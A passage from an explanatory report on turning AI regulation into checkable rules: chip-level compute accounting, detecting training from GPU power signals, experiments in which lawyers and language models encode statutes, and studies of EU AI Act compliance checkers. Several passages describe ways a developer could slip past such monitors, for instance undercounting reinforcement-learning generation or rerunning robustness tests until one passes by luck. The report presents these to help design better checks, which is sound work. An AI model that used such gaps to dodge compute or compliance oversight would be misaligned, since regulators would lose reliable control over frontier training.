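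Reinforcement learning makes these reruns less conclusive. In ordinary training, the verifier can require the developer to use the data in a verifiably random order, which makes a false transcript much harder to construct. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own data during training, so there is no complete dataset to shuffle beforehand. Baker and colleagues think that checking how the model generated the data might make up for this.

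Even if every certificate is accurate, some may be missing. Baker and colleagues would look for missing certificates by comparing the chip-hours certified with the chip-hours available, a method they call compute accounting. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover 6.9 million, the other 300,000 might be idle time, repairs or an undeclared job. On chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, 300,000 chip-hours are enough for about 4.3 × 10^23 operations. This is far below a threshold of 10^26 but above the EU's 10^23 criterion, so a regulator applying the EU criterion would have to investigate.

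### Which chips belong to one run

Laws refer to training runs, which have to be identified from the chips, cables and jobs in a data centre. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report based on a 2024 workshop, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest using the network to do this. Training an advanced model requires very fast links between chips, so a trustworthy record of those links shows which chips could have worked together.

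Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could create that record:

1. The operator declares which chips may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the chips that its own accelerator will send data to.
3. It obtains a public encryption key for each of them, either from an outside authority that approves the connection or from a stored table.
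4. It creates a key for its own outgoing data and sends an encrypted copy to each chip on the list.
5. The recipients decrypt that key, and from then on only they can read what the accelerator sends.

This establishes which machines could exchange data with each other, but not what counts as a single training run. A cluster may train one model this week and another the next, or both at once, and one run may use machines in several buildings.

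The itemised receipts show which chips' work could have influenced a given set of weights, which can be determined even when nobody can say where one run ends and another begins. However, the work they list isn't always the work that counts legally. If a server that tests the model sends a score back to the training cluster, the server's entire count goes onto the list, although the EU guidelines exclude purely diagnostic work. The method can also omit work that the guidelines include. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating examples of reasoning, but the guidelines count rejected samples if the developer needed them to make a selection. Both are encoding errors, and they would occur even if every chip counted perfectly.

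### Adding up checkpoints and sites

In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the operator switches each accelerator off and on at the start to clear its memory, and the count of computation begins at zero. The legal total, however, may include computation done months earlier on other machines. When a developer loads a checkpoint to continue training, the guarantee processor therefore needs a record of the computation already used to train it, which a signed log exported with the checkpoint could provide. Because the log lists each chip separately, a second site could add its own work without counting anything twice.

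Many files will arrive without a log, including text collected from the web and checkpoints from older chips. Petrie and Aarne propose two ways to handle such files. An auditor could inspect a file and sign its hash, confirming for instance that people wrote the text. Alternatively, the device could impose a waiting period on outside data. In their example, each run stops at 10^26 operations and a checkpoint can't re-enter the system for three months. A developer who kept continuing from the last checkpoint would need ten runs to reach 10^27 operations. Petrie and Aarne say this would take at least 30 months, but the nine waits between ten runs add up to only 27.

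A delay slows the accumulation of compute but doesn't measure it. California's statute adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to a model's total, however much time has passed. A device that started again from zero after three months could therefore return false for a model whose total under the statute was 2 × 10^26. Negotiators might accept a limit on the rate of accumulation in an international agreement, but California's rule depends on the total.

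California also keeps separate totals for the model and the developer. If one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it, the model's total can be calculated from the receipts, but each company's total also requires a record of which company each job belonged to.

### Telling training from inference

Inference uses only the forward pass, while training adds the backward pass and an update to the weights. A device might detect training by either addition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates watching for changes to the weights in memory as moderately feasible and less than three years away. It rejects the popular idea of recognising training by its more precise number formats, because developers have trained large models with low precision.

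Three studies from 2026 tested whether software could recognise training from physical signals alone. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, to avoid relying on readings from the operator's software. Both pairs trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases.

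Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but needed no examples of training runs. His software learned what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged anything different.

| Study | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | nine Nvidia GPU models, with up to eight chips working together; 1,404 runs totalling about 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accuracy across all the runs; 97.6% on ordinary types of job that the classifier had not seen |
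| Gargiulo and Kulp | one H200; 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work, on models that the classifier had not seen |
| Kimpson | one H200; 23.4 hours of recordings with a small model of 168 million parameters | flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows with undeclared training; one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

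These are good results for such simple signals, although both classifiers did worse when the researchers disguised the training. The largest test involved only eight chips at a time, and in a data centre even small error rates would produce many errors. Kimpson's monitor raised a single false alarm, which is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if it raised one every 8.8 hours on each chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of half-minute windows as training. At that rate, a chip that only served customers would receive 88 wrong labels a day. An auditor could cope by averaging results over many chips and days, but a device that blocked jobs based on a single window would often stop lawful work.

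Kimpson's approach also depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. In one test, he built the reference from text generation alone, leaving out idle time and the reading of prompts. The monitor's alarm was then on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among its training jobs. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning consists largely of the model generating text as it attempts tasks, which uses chips in the same way as answering customers. A developer may also use separate groups of chips for generating text and for updating the model.

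The labels in these studies don't account for long gaps between weight updates. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's collection contains at least one complete update, and Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains one. If a chip spent ten minutes generating attempts at a task between updates during reinforcement learning, Kimpson's definition would classify nearly all of that time as "not training". That would be legally wrong, because California's law counts the computation used for reinforcement learning.

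Suppose a developer uses 0.5 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and 0.7 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, and 80% of the reinforcement learning operations generate the model's attempts at tasks. The legal total is 1.2 × 10^26. A meter that counted only the work labelled as training would show 0.64 × 10^26, well below the threshold, and better sensors wouldn't correct this because the error is in how the rule was encoded.

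The writing counts as part of training because the text later helps to change the weights. Receipts or certificates could record that connection, but a power reading from one chip can't. Even with such records, the right label may not exist when the text is written, since a developer could decide months later to train on answers that the model first wrote for customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models do more of their computing at inference and fine-tuning becomes more powerful.

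### Which parts of a legal definition a device can check

The table below sorts the main elements of California's definitions, and two from the EU guidelines, by where an answer about each could come from. It assumes that the guarantee processors exist and work.

| Element | Source of the answer | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on each accelerator | visible on the chip | the count may be an estimate and includes work that the law leaves out |
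| Accelerators that exchanged data | visible on the chip | they may have worked on more than one model |
| Changes to the model's weights | visible on the chip, if the device can read its memory | text generation between updates leaves the weights unchanged |
| Whether a job is fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or customer service | signed declaration | the verifier has to test the code or repeat part of the job |
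| Computation before the model reached these chips | signed declaration | older chips issue no receipts |
| Computation the developer "intends to use" | signed declaration | plans change |
| The developer's identity and revenue | signed declaration | a regulator has to check company records |
| Whether synthetic data is publicly accessible (EU) | signed declaration | the guidelines don't settle borderline cases |
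| Broad training data and generality of output | human judgement | only the extreme cases are obvious |
| Whether a later modification is "material" | human judgement | the answer depends on how courts read the word |
| Whether work is "purely diagnostic" (EU) | human judgement | a test result may also guide further training |

A device can more easily show that a model isn't a frontier model than that it is one. A complete count below 10^26 is enough to exclude the model, regardless of how broad its training data was. A model with a higher count is a frontier model only if it also meets the other conditions, some of which a person must assess.

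Petrie and colleagues give another example of a purpose that a chip can't detect: a search for security flaws may look identical whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. They also doubt that anyone can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for an automatic check.

### What exists in 2026

Nvidia has already sold chips designed to detect a particular use and limit it, though for commercial reasons. In February 2021, when gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, the company announced that software for its GeForce RTX 3060 would detect the calculation used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the card's mining speed by about half. A month later, Nvidia told the technology site The Verge that it had accidentally released a version of the software that removed the limit in some configurations. The limiter only had to detect one published algorithm, which is much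 easier than detecting every form of AI training.

Some of the parts needed for checking AI rules are already in use. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation has provided the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, but a regulator would still need a tamper-resistant way to collect them. Secure boot is common. Several chip makers offer or have announced Confidential Computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group. Baker and colleagues doubt that existing versions are secure enough to settle disputes between states. Developers have released a limited form of workload certificate as open-source software.

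The more ambitious mechanisms are still designs, including the interlock, the count across many chips, the automatic compute cap and certificates that cover everything a data centre does. By 2025 engineers had built an early prototype of a guarantee processor that measured power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed the wider framework at an early design stage in April 2026.

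Petrie and Aarne estimated that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. Adding a device to existing servers would be quicker, but the device would be easier to separate from the accelerator it is supposed to monitor.

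## Experiments on translating law into code, by people and by language models

Correcting a rule in a guarantee processor would mean collecting signatures again, so it matters how often people get an encoding right before anyone relies on it. The experiments so far used ordinary software, not chips. Researchers gave legal texts to lawyers, programmers or language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and examined the code they wrote.

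### Lawyers coding the same sections separately

In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia encoded the same sections of the country's Copyright Act without talking to one another. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) compares the results. The assistants used Turnip, a language that has markers for obligations, permissions and prohibitions and, like Catala, lets one rule override another. A Turnip coder first defines atoms, which are simple predicates such as "the person is reporting news", and then combines them into if-then rules.

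In the first week, the assistants encoded four copyright exceptions that let people use works for purposes such as research, parody and news reporting. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a shared list of atoms, then separately encoded three sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers measured how much of each pair's code matched before and after tidying up differences in naming, tense and structure.

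| Average match between two coders | Week 1, no contact | Week 2, after agreeing on atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, tidied | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, tidied | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures probably understate how much the coders agreed, because they compare the text of the code rather than the answers it gives. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two. For a provision that excludes computer programs, two assistants wrote different versions that both work. One put the exclusion in the rule's conditions, and the other wrote three rules, including an exception.

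Other differences affected the law's meaning. The Act lists matters that a decision-maker must consider when judging whether a use for research is fair. One of the three assistants coded these matters as plain facts, omitting the obligation to consider them. Another merged "research or study" into a single atom, although a court had considered the two separately. The assistants marked vague phrases, such as "sufficient acknowledgment", with an asterisk for a person to interpret.

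*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a similar experiment with eight law students in Dhaka. Working in two groups of four, they followed a fixed procedure for turning each sentence into atoms. With training and monitoring, the groups' atoms matched 88.9% of the time and their rules 86.7%. When they worked independently on other sections, the figures fell to 46.83% and 18.05%. The monitoring and the change of sections may each explain part of the difference. The change of sections also complicates the Australian comparison.

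High agreement between groups doesn't guarantee that their encodings are correct. The Copyright Act defines copyright as a set of exclusive rights "unless the contrary intention appears", a standard drafting phrase meaning that the word may have a different sense elsewhere in the Act. The paper's sample encoding treats a contrary intention as a reason why no copyright exists in the work. Two groups that followed this example would produce matching encodings with the same error.

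### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy rule

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested whether finished software gave correct advice. They asked 15 teams to build a web tool from an excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code that lists debts a person still owes after bankruptcy. The excerpt covered debts from fraud, family support such as child maintenance, and student loans, which a court can cancel only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours, and all finished early.

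The structure of the list is settled law. Each debt stands alone, so a tool has to check all three kinds. Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from each type of team. A common mistake was to stop after the first match:

```
# wrong: a parent with a student loan never hears about the loan
if owes_child_support:    advise on child support
elif has_student_loan:    advise on student loans

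# right: checks every debt
if owes_child_support:    advise on child support
if has_student_loan:      advise on student loans
```

A tool for AI developers with the same error might show a company its duty to publish a safety framework but omit its duty to report incidents.

Several teams of computer scientists thought the excerpt let people escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right", but the pair kept to their reading of the text. The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes on legal research, compared with 31 for the law students.

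The law students generally understood the rule but had trouble conveying it to their partners. They wrote outlines or drew flowcharts that often didn't specify what should happen after each answer, and their partners filled the gaps. In half the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the program's files fitted together and eventually wrote the instructions as pseudocode.

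With only one success in six and one in nine, the results are too few to show whether adding a lawyer helps, but having a lawyer on the team did not guarantee a correct tool.

None of the nine computer science teams recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six asked users whether it applied to them, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left hardship out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Asking the user is faithful to the statute, but few debtors could answer. The British Nationality Act program similarly left "good character" open.

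Five of the six mixed teams replaced the phrase with tests stricter than the ones courts use, because strict tests were easier to code. For example, many of the law students replaced the judgement of whether a debtor had a "minimal" standard of living with a comparison to the federal poverty line. This disadvantaged debtors, because courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above that line. The sixth team's tool referred users to a lawyer.

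Participants didn't recognise the errors in their tools. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 were willing to put their tool on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students accepted use on a website, but none accepted use by clerks to decide cases. Escher and colleagues caution against applying these results to companies with large budgets and long timelines, which can test far more thoroughly than students can in an afternoon.

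### Extracting testable rules from AI policy

Language models can do this work much more cheaply. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, built a system called Policy-to-Tests that extracts rules from policy documents. It processed eight articles of the EU AI Act for about $3.50, where the researchers estimate that experienced annotators would need four to seven hours. The full process has six steps, some of them optional:

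1. Software splits the document into paragraphs and picks out those likely to contain a duty, a ban or an exception.
2. A language model turns each paragraph into rules with fixed fields, including who must act, under what conditions, with what exceptions, and what they must do.
3. A model acting as a judge looks for missing or inconsistent fields, and another makes small repairs.
4. A logic solver looks for contradictions between rules.
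5. Software merges duplicates.
6. A model tags each rule as testable or not, depending on whether an objective pass-or-fail check exists, and suggests what evidence the check could use.

A logic solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Here it looks for cases where one rule requires something that another forbids. Suppose one rule requires a company to keep all chat logs and another forbids it to keep children's chat logs. The solver would report a contradiction for children's logs, provided both rules use the same predicate for keeping a log. If the language model wrote "retains records" in one rule and "keeps logs" in the other, the solver would treat them as unrelated and report nothing. It also can't detect a rule that misstates the source but contradicts no other rule. Datla and colleagues measured the effects of the judge, the repairs and the merging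 of duplicates, but not those of the solver.

They compared the output with rules that human annotators had extracted from the same documents:

| Document | Unique rules | Tagged as testable | Coverage | Field similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency | 117 | 43.6% | 0.71 | 0.26 |
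| US health-privacy rule (HIPAA) | 77 | 85.7% | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The annotators identified the passages that contain rules, and coverage is the share of these for which the system produced at least one rule, even a wrong one. For the AI Act, this was 11 of 20 passages on average. Field similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the system's entry in each field matches the annotators' entry, and a language model scores most fields. A value of 0.24 is low, although differences in wording or detail can reduce it without changing what a rule requires. The paper's abstract says the extracted rules closely match human baselines, a description that is much more accurate for finding the right passages than for stating what they require.

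The 33.3% figure represents 17 rules. A model wrote these rules and a model gave them that label, after the system had missed nearly half of the relevant passages. Human annotators also judged testability, and two annotators usually agreed (an agreement score of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the published accuracy of the model's tags is identical to coverage for all four documents. This would happen if the scoring counted a tag as right whenever the system found the passage and wrong whenever it missed it, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of whether the tags are correct.

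The ranking is still plausible. Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight, while much of the health-privacy rule concerns who may disclose which records. None of the 17 testable AI Act rules could be checked from a system's inputs and outputs, compared with 31 of the 66 testable health-privacy rules. To check the AI Act rules, an auditor would need other evidence, such as logs or configuration files.

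Datla and colleagues also used three of the health-privacy rules as safeguards for an AI assistant. Across 60 prompts, violations fell from 34% to 5%. A language model judged violations against the extracted rules, so the drop is evidence that the assistant followed those rules, but it doesn't test whether the rules match the law. Known errors in extracting rules include dropped qualifiers, missed cross-references, and failure to distinguish "may", "should" and "shall".

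### Language models writing Catala

Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, used the published Catala versions of French tax and benefits law as reference translations. They split these into single provisions, trained several models on 416 of them and tested the models on 89 others. Each model also received the declarations of the quantities and data types involved, which a human coder would normally have to write.

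| Measure | What it compares | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | whether the code follows Catala's grammar | 93.3% |
| CodeBLEU | wording, keywords, structure and the flow of values | 61.2% |
| ChrF | short runs of characters | 77.3% |
| BERTScore | similarity of meaning, as a language model estimates it | 82.9% |
| Tree edit distance | changes needed to make the two structures identical (lower is better) | 37.5% |

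Catala is too rare for most models to have learned it, so examples made a large difference. Without further training, GPT-4.1 wrote valid code for 2.2% of provisions when given no examples and 88.8% when given 16.

None of these measures involves running the code on a household and checking the amount, so a model can lose marks for harmless differences. One model lost marks for writing "on or before 30 April" where the human version had "before 1 May". The researchers had a few tests that did check amounts this way, but these applied to whole programs, so the researchers left them for later work.

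A serious error can also leave the model's code almost identical to the human version. In one housing-benefit provision, the human version applied an amount of €8,181 until the end of September 2023, but the model's version applied it until the end of December. The model's version would therefore use the old amount for three extra months. Catala would report a conflict only if someone had also encoded a new amount from October with the same priority.

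Invented dates were a typical mistake. Another model output left out an exception introduced by "except in the case of", used a single condition for everything, and wasn't valid Catala. Lorenzo and colleagues think the models could help a lawyer and programmer working together, but don't claim the code is usable as it stands.

### Benefits rules and stronger models

Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute ran four experiments on food-assistance and Medicaid rules from seven US states, mostly in 2024. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes their tests of GPT-4o and two chatbots, first on answering eligibility questions and summarising policy, then on extracting rules and writing code. Answers about who was eligible for a programme averaged 4.5 out of 5 for relevance but only 2.0 for completeness, so code built from them would lack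 conditions.

The two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies. The researchers assessed the code qualitatively and found that models did better with detailed prompts and simple policy logic. Anything complex still needed outside knowledge and repeated human review.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had newer ones translate US tax forms and their instructions into code, with one function for each box on a form. They then ran the programs on tax returns that accountants had written and the models had never seen. The table shows the share of returns with every value correct:

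| Model | Answering directly, with web search | Translating in one pass | Debugging its own code | Repairing wrong boxes one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

The last column shows results for the researchers' own method, which compares each box with the correct value on a separate set of returns and has the model rewrite any function that gets a box wrong. This method helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, but both Claude models did better with ordinary debugging. With either method, feedback from worked examples usually improved the results a lot. One wrong box can make a whole return wrong, which is why Claude Opus 5.5 got 89.3% of boxes right in one pass but only 52.5% of returns.

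Han and colleagues give the size of the test set as 51 returns, but their percentages fit 40 returns for the programs and 50 for the models that answered directly. The first column may therefore cover different cases from the others. The more important limit is that officials had already interpreted the statute when they wrote the forms, so the models only had to follow instructions meant for ordinary taxpayers.

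### Code that runs and code that is faithful

A program can also score perfectly on a few dozen tax returns and still contain an encoding error. Han and colleagues publish a function that caps the deduction for state and local taxes. Under the law, the cap starts at $40,000 and falls by 30 cents for every dollar of modified adjusted gross income above $500,000. The code uses ordinary adjusted gross income instead, with a comment that the two are roughly equal.

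Adjusted gross income and modified adjusted gross income differ for people who can exclude foreign earnings from their taxable income. Suppose a couple has an adjusted gross income of $450,000 plus $100,000 of excluded foreign earnings. Their modified adjusted gross income is $550,000, so the cap should be $25,000, but the code as printed gives $40,000.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts such silent errors with errors that are obvious when the program runs. In tests of a model from January 2024, one program called a function that didn't exist, so it failed at once and was easy to fix. Two others were wrong but ran, and were at first accepted as correct. One of them contained a check that was true whatever the facts. A check that "every model on the list has a safety report" would likewise always pass if a programming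 mistake left the list empty, because there would be no model without a report. The remedy is to include test cases that should fail.

### Whose encoding is the answer key?

Most of these studies score code against a version that people wrote, which assumes that the human version is right. But the human coders also had to interpret the law. In the Catala data, some dates in the human code don't appear in the legal text that the models received, so the coders must have found them elsewhere. A model would lose marks for leaving out those dates, even if its code matched the text it received.

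*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that rated 60% of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation as equal to or better than manual ones. Scoring GPT-4's versions by their similarity to the manual ones would penalize those that were better.

Witt and colleagues don't say how accurate their coders were, because only a court can settle what an Australian statute means, and Australian courts don't give advisory opinions. California's SB 53 would pose the same problem, since it is unclear whether a model counts as a frontier model when one company trains it and another fine-tunes it past the threshold. Anyone writing an answer key would have to pick one reading and mark the other wrong.

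In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) compare encodings with each other, so they don't need an answer key. They had nine language models encode ten EU provisions, including the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Each encoding was a tree of yes-or-no conditions leading to one conclusion, such as "this practice is prohibited". Another model matched conditions that meant the same thing across encodings, and a solver then searched for every combination of facts on which two encodings disagreed.

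The models split evenly on whether the Act prohibits an AI system that categorises people by race from biometric data, such as photographs of their faces, for law enforcement. Legal commentators disagree about this too. The difficulty probably comes from the end of the provision, which exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and then mentions categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Two simplified readings look like this:

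```
reading 1:  banned = infers_race and not (labels_dataset or police_use)
reading 2:  banned = infers_race and not labels_dataset

they disagree when:
    infers_race = true, police_use = true, labels_dataset = false
```

A language model then turns such a combination into a short story, for example about a police force sorting camera images by race. A lawyer can judge the story without reading any code. Vernie and Grabmair found that encodings with very similar structures could still disagree on many cases, so comparing the text or structure of two programs is a poor way to tell whether they make the same decisions.

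The method can miss disagreements. If one encoding splits a concept into three conditions and another treats it as one, the solver can compare them only at the level they share. The model that matches conditions may also pair the wrong ones. And if all nine models misread a provision in the same way, the solver will find no disagreement.

### Applying the results to rules in hardware

None of these experiments encoded a compute threshold or connected the code to a meter. The facts came from users, test files or made-up cases, so the results cover encoding errors but not measurement errors. They also don't show how a blocking device would perform, since no computing job depended on the code's output.

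The share of testable rules doesn't carry over directly to chips either. Policy-to-Tests counts a rule as testable if any of several kinds of evidence could be used to check it, including software repositories, training data and access records. Much less evidence is available to a chip. On the other hand, Articles 8 to 15 contain no compute thresholds, so the figure of a third doesn't estimate how many of the rules hardware designers have in mind are testable.

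Accuracy on sample cases is also less reassuring when the people subject to a rule want to avoid it. A tax program that fails on one rare kind of income may harm few people. But a developer planning a billion-dollar training run could look for a similar gap in the rule a chip enforces and design the run to exploit it, even if the code had passed every ordinary test.

An exhaustive comparison would suit hardware better. Before governments sign a rule that will be installed on chips, each could have its own lawyers and programmers encode the agreed text, and a solver could list every case on which the versions differ. A rule that depends on ten yes-or-no facts has only 1,024 possible cases, few enough for people to check by hand. The negotiators would first have to agree on those ten facts, as the Australian coders did with their atoms, because the solver can't compare encodings that describe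 a case in different terms.

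## Studies of software that checks compliance with the EU AI Act

Dozens of websites offer to check whether a company's AI system complies with the EU AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 of these checkers through ordinary web searches and studied 12 of them. One of the 12 had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so a mistake in it could mislead many people.

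The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are allowed but must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which range from risk management to cybersecurity. Providers of customer-service chatbots mostly have to make clear that users are talking to a machine, and providers of spam filters have almost no duties.

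Tao and colleagues used these four cases as test scenarios and added two more, a model built only for research and a company that offers a general-purpose model. Eight of the checkers are questionnaires. The researchers filled in each one for all six scenarios and collected 48 reports. The other four checkers are two chatbots and two technical tools that analyse a model's documentation or test results.

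### Which parts of the Act the checkers cover

The table shows how many checkers of each type dealt with some of the Act's main provisions:

| Provision | 8 questionnaires | 2 chatbots | 2 technical tools | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Risk management, data governance, documentation, information for deployers, human oversight (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14, each) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
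| Record-keeping (Article 12) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Registration (Article 49) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A company can therefore use a typical questionnaire to learn that it probably has duties, but not whether it is meeting them. Classification takes only a few questions, whereas Articles 9 to 15 require evidence about datasets, logs and working practices. The Policy-to-Tests experiment had the same difficulty. Some of the questionnaires are offered only as classification tools. The chatbots' wide coverage is also less impressive than it looks, because they will discuss almost any article on request.

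None of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a legal conclusion. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) set a much higher standard for automatic checks, whose inputs should cover every relevant fact, be up to date, and be attestable, so that a verifier doesn't have to rely on the claims of an untrusted supplier. They worry most about software that passes a system that breaks the law, because nobody then fixes the system.

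A questionnaire that a manager fills in from memory doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions. If the manager doesn't know that the company's interview software also scores candidates' emotions, the checker may give an answer that is correct for the facts entered but wrong for the actual software, which is a measurement error. Tao and colleagues worked from prepared fact sheets, so ordinary users would probably get worse results.

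### A missing condition and a changeable answer

One questionnaire, the TÜV Risk Navigator, listed "real-time biometric identification" as a prohibited practice and classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected it. A rival checker from TRAIL ML described the practice as real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, which is much closer to Article 5. Written as code, the two questions look like this:

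```
# TÜV Risk Navigator
prohibited = real_time_biometric_identification

# TRAIL ML
prohibited = real_time_biometric_identification
             and remote
             and in_public_places
             and for_law_enforcement
```

If a company uses cameras to recognise its own staff at the office door, the first test returns true and the second returns false. The second result is correct for this ban, which concerns law enforcement, although other parts of the Act may still apply. The first result is an encoding error, because the user has described the system correctly and the Act's text is clear on the point. A full encoding would also need the Act's exceptions for the police, such as searches for missing persons.

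Users of the TÜV tool could get past the question only by selecting "none of the practices mentioned", an answer that Tao and colleagues call legally inaccurate. Users therefore had to give a false answer to get the right classification, and anyone who later relied on the saved answers would have a wrong description of the system.

One of the chatbots, EU AI Act Insight, gave different answers to the same prompt when it ran on different language models. It wrongly classified a system as prohibited when using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but correctly classified it as high-risk when using GPT-5, from 2025. Both models are old by now, but a chatbot's legal conclusions can evidently change when its supplier switches models, even if its instructions stay the same. A company that saves such an answer should record which model produced it.

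In another conversation, a checker first classified a system as prohibited, then correctly changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. But a user might also get a checker to change a correct answer by objecting, and a developer who wants a lenient classification has an incentive to try.

The questionnaires' reports were often vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is appropriate because a checker can lack a fact that decides the case, but the reports often didn't distinguish missing facts from conditions in the law. Tao and colleagues recommend stating the current conclusion, naming the unresolved fact, and explaining how the answer would change once it is known. A branching questionnaire already contains the information needed to do this.

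Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identified the user's role. Omitting the role is a serious flaw because the Act gives different duties to providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. A shop that buys a chatbot could receive a list of tasks that only the chatbot's developer can carry out.

Tao and colleagues did not set a definitive legal answer for each of the 48 reports, because the right answer can depend on detailed facts and exceptions. Without those answers, their study can't measure what share of the reports were wrong. It gives examples of mistakes and shows which articles the checkers covered, but a checker could cover every article and still apply them badly.

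### Turning "appropriate levels" into a number

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, tried to automate checks for the requirements that most questionnaires leave out. Their software has 43 pass-or-fail criteria, mainly for Articles 8 to 15. It applies 15 before deployment, 14 at deployment and 14 while the system is running. Each test saves a record naming the relevant article.

One criterion requires a new risk assessment if the documents a chatbot looks up before answering have changed since the last assessment. A computer can check this by comparing a fingerprint of the document collection with the one on file from that assessment. In one of Paul and Nandy's case studies, staff rebuilt the collection every week without reassessing the chatbot. Over six weeks, its rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model's parameters hadn't changed,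 so a check on the model alone would have found nothing.

Article 15 is harder to code because it requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without giving any numbers. For robustness, Paul and Nandy calculate a minimum pass rate on a set of simulated attacks:

```
threshold = the higher of
    floor
    baseline - allowed_drop
```

The baseline is the pass rate the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The allowed drop is how far performance may fall below that claim. The floor is a minimum for the field, which the provider takes from a published benchmark or official standard. The software records all three with their sources.

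Suppose a system resists 91% of the attacks in a test. Whether it passes depends on what the provider has declared:

| Baseline | Allowed drop | Floor | Threshold | Result at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3 points | 90% | 94% | fail |
| 92% | 3 points | 90% | 90% | pass |
| 97% | 8 points | 90% | 90% | pass |
| 97% | 3 points | 95% | 95% | fail |

In the second row, the provider passes because it made a more modest claim about the same system. A provider can also pass by allowing a larger drop, as in the third row. Only the floor limits these choices, so whoever sets the floor largely decides what "appropriate" means. The software also checks that the threshold is no lower than the floor. This is always true if the software calculates the threshold from the formula, so the check is useful only when somebody enters the threshold by hand.

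The result also depends on the size of the test. Paul and Nandy used 200 simulated attacks on their chatbot. With a threshold of 90%, a system whose true rate is 88% would pass a test of that size by luck a little more than one time in five. A provider who could keep repeating the test with new attacks would benefit from this measurement error.

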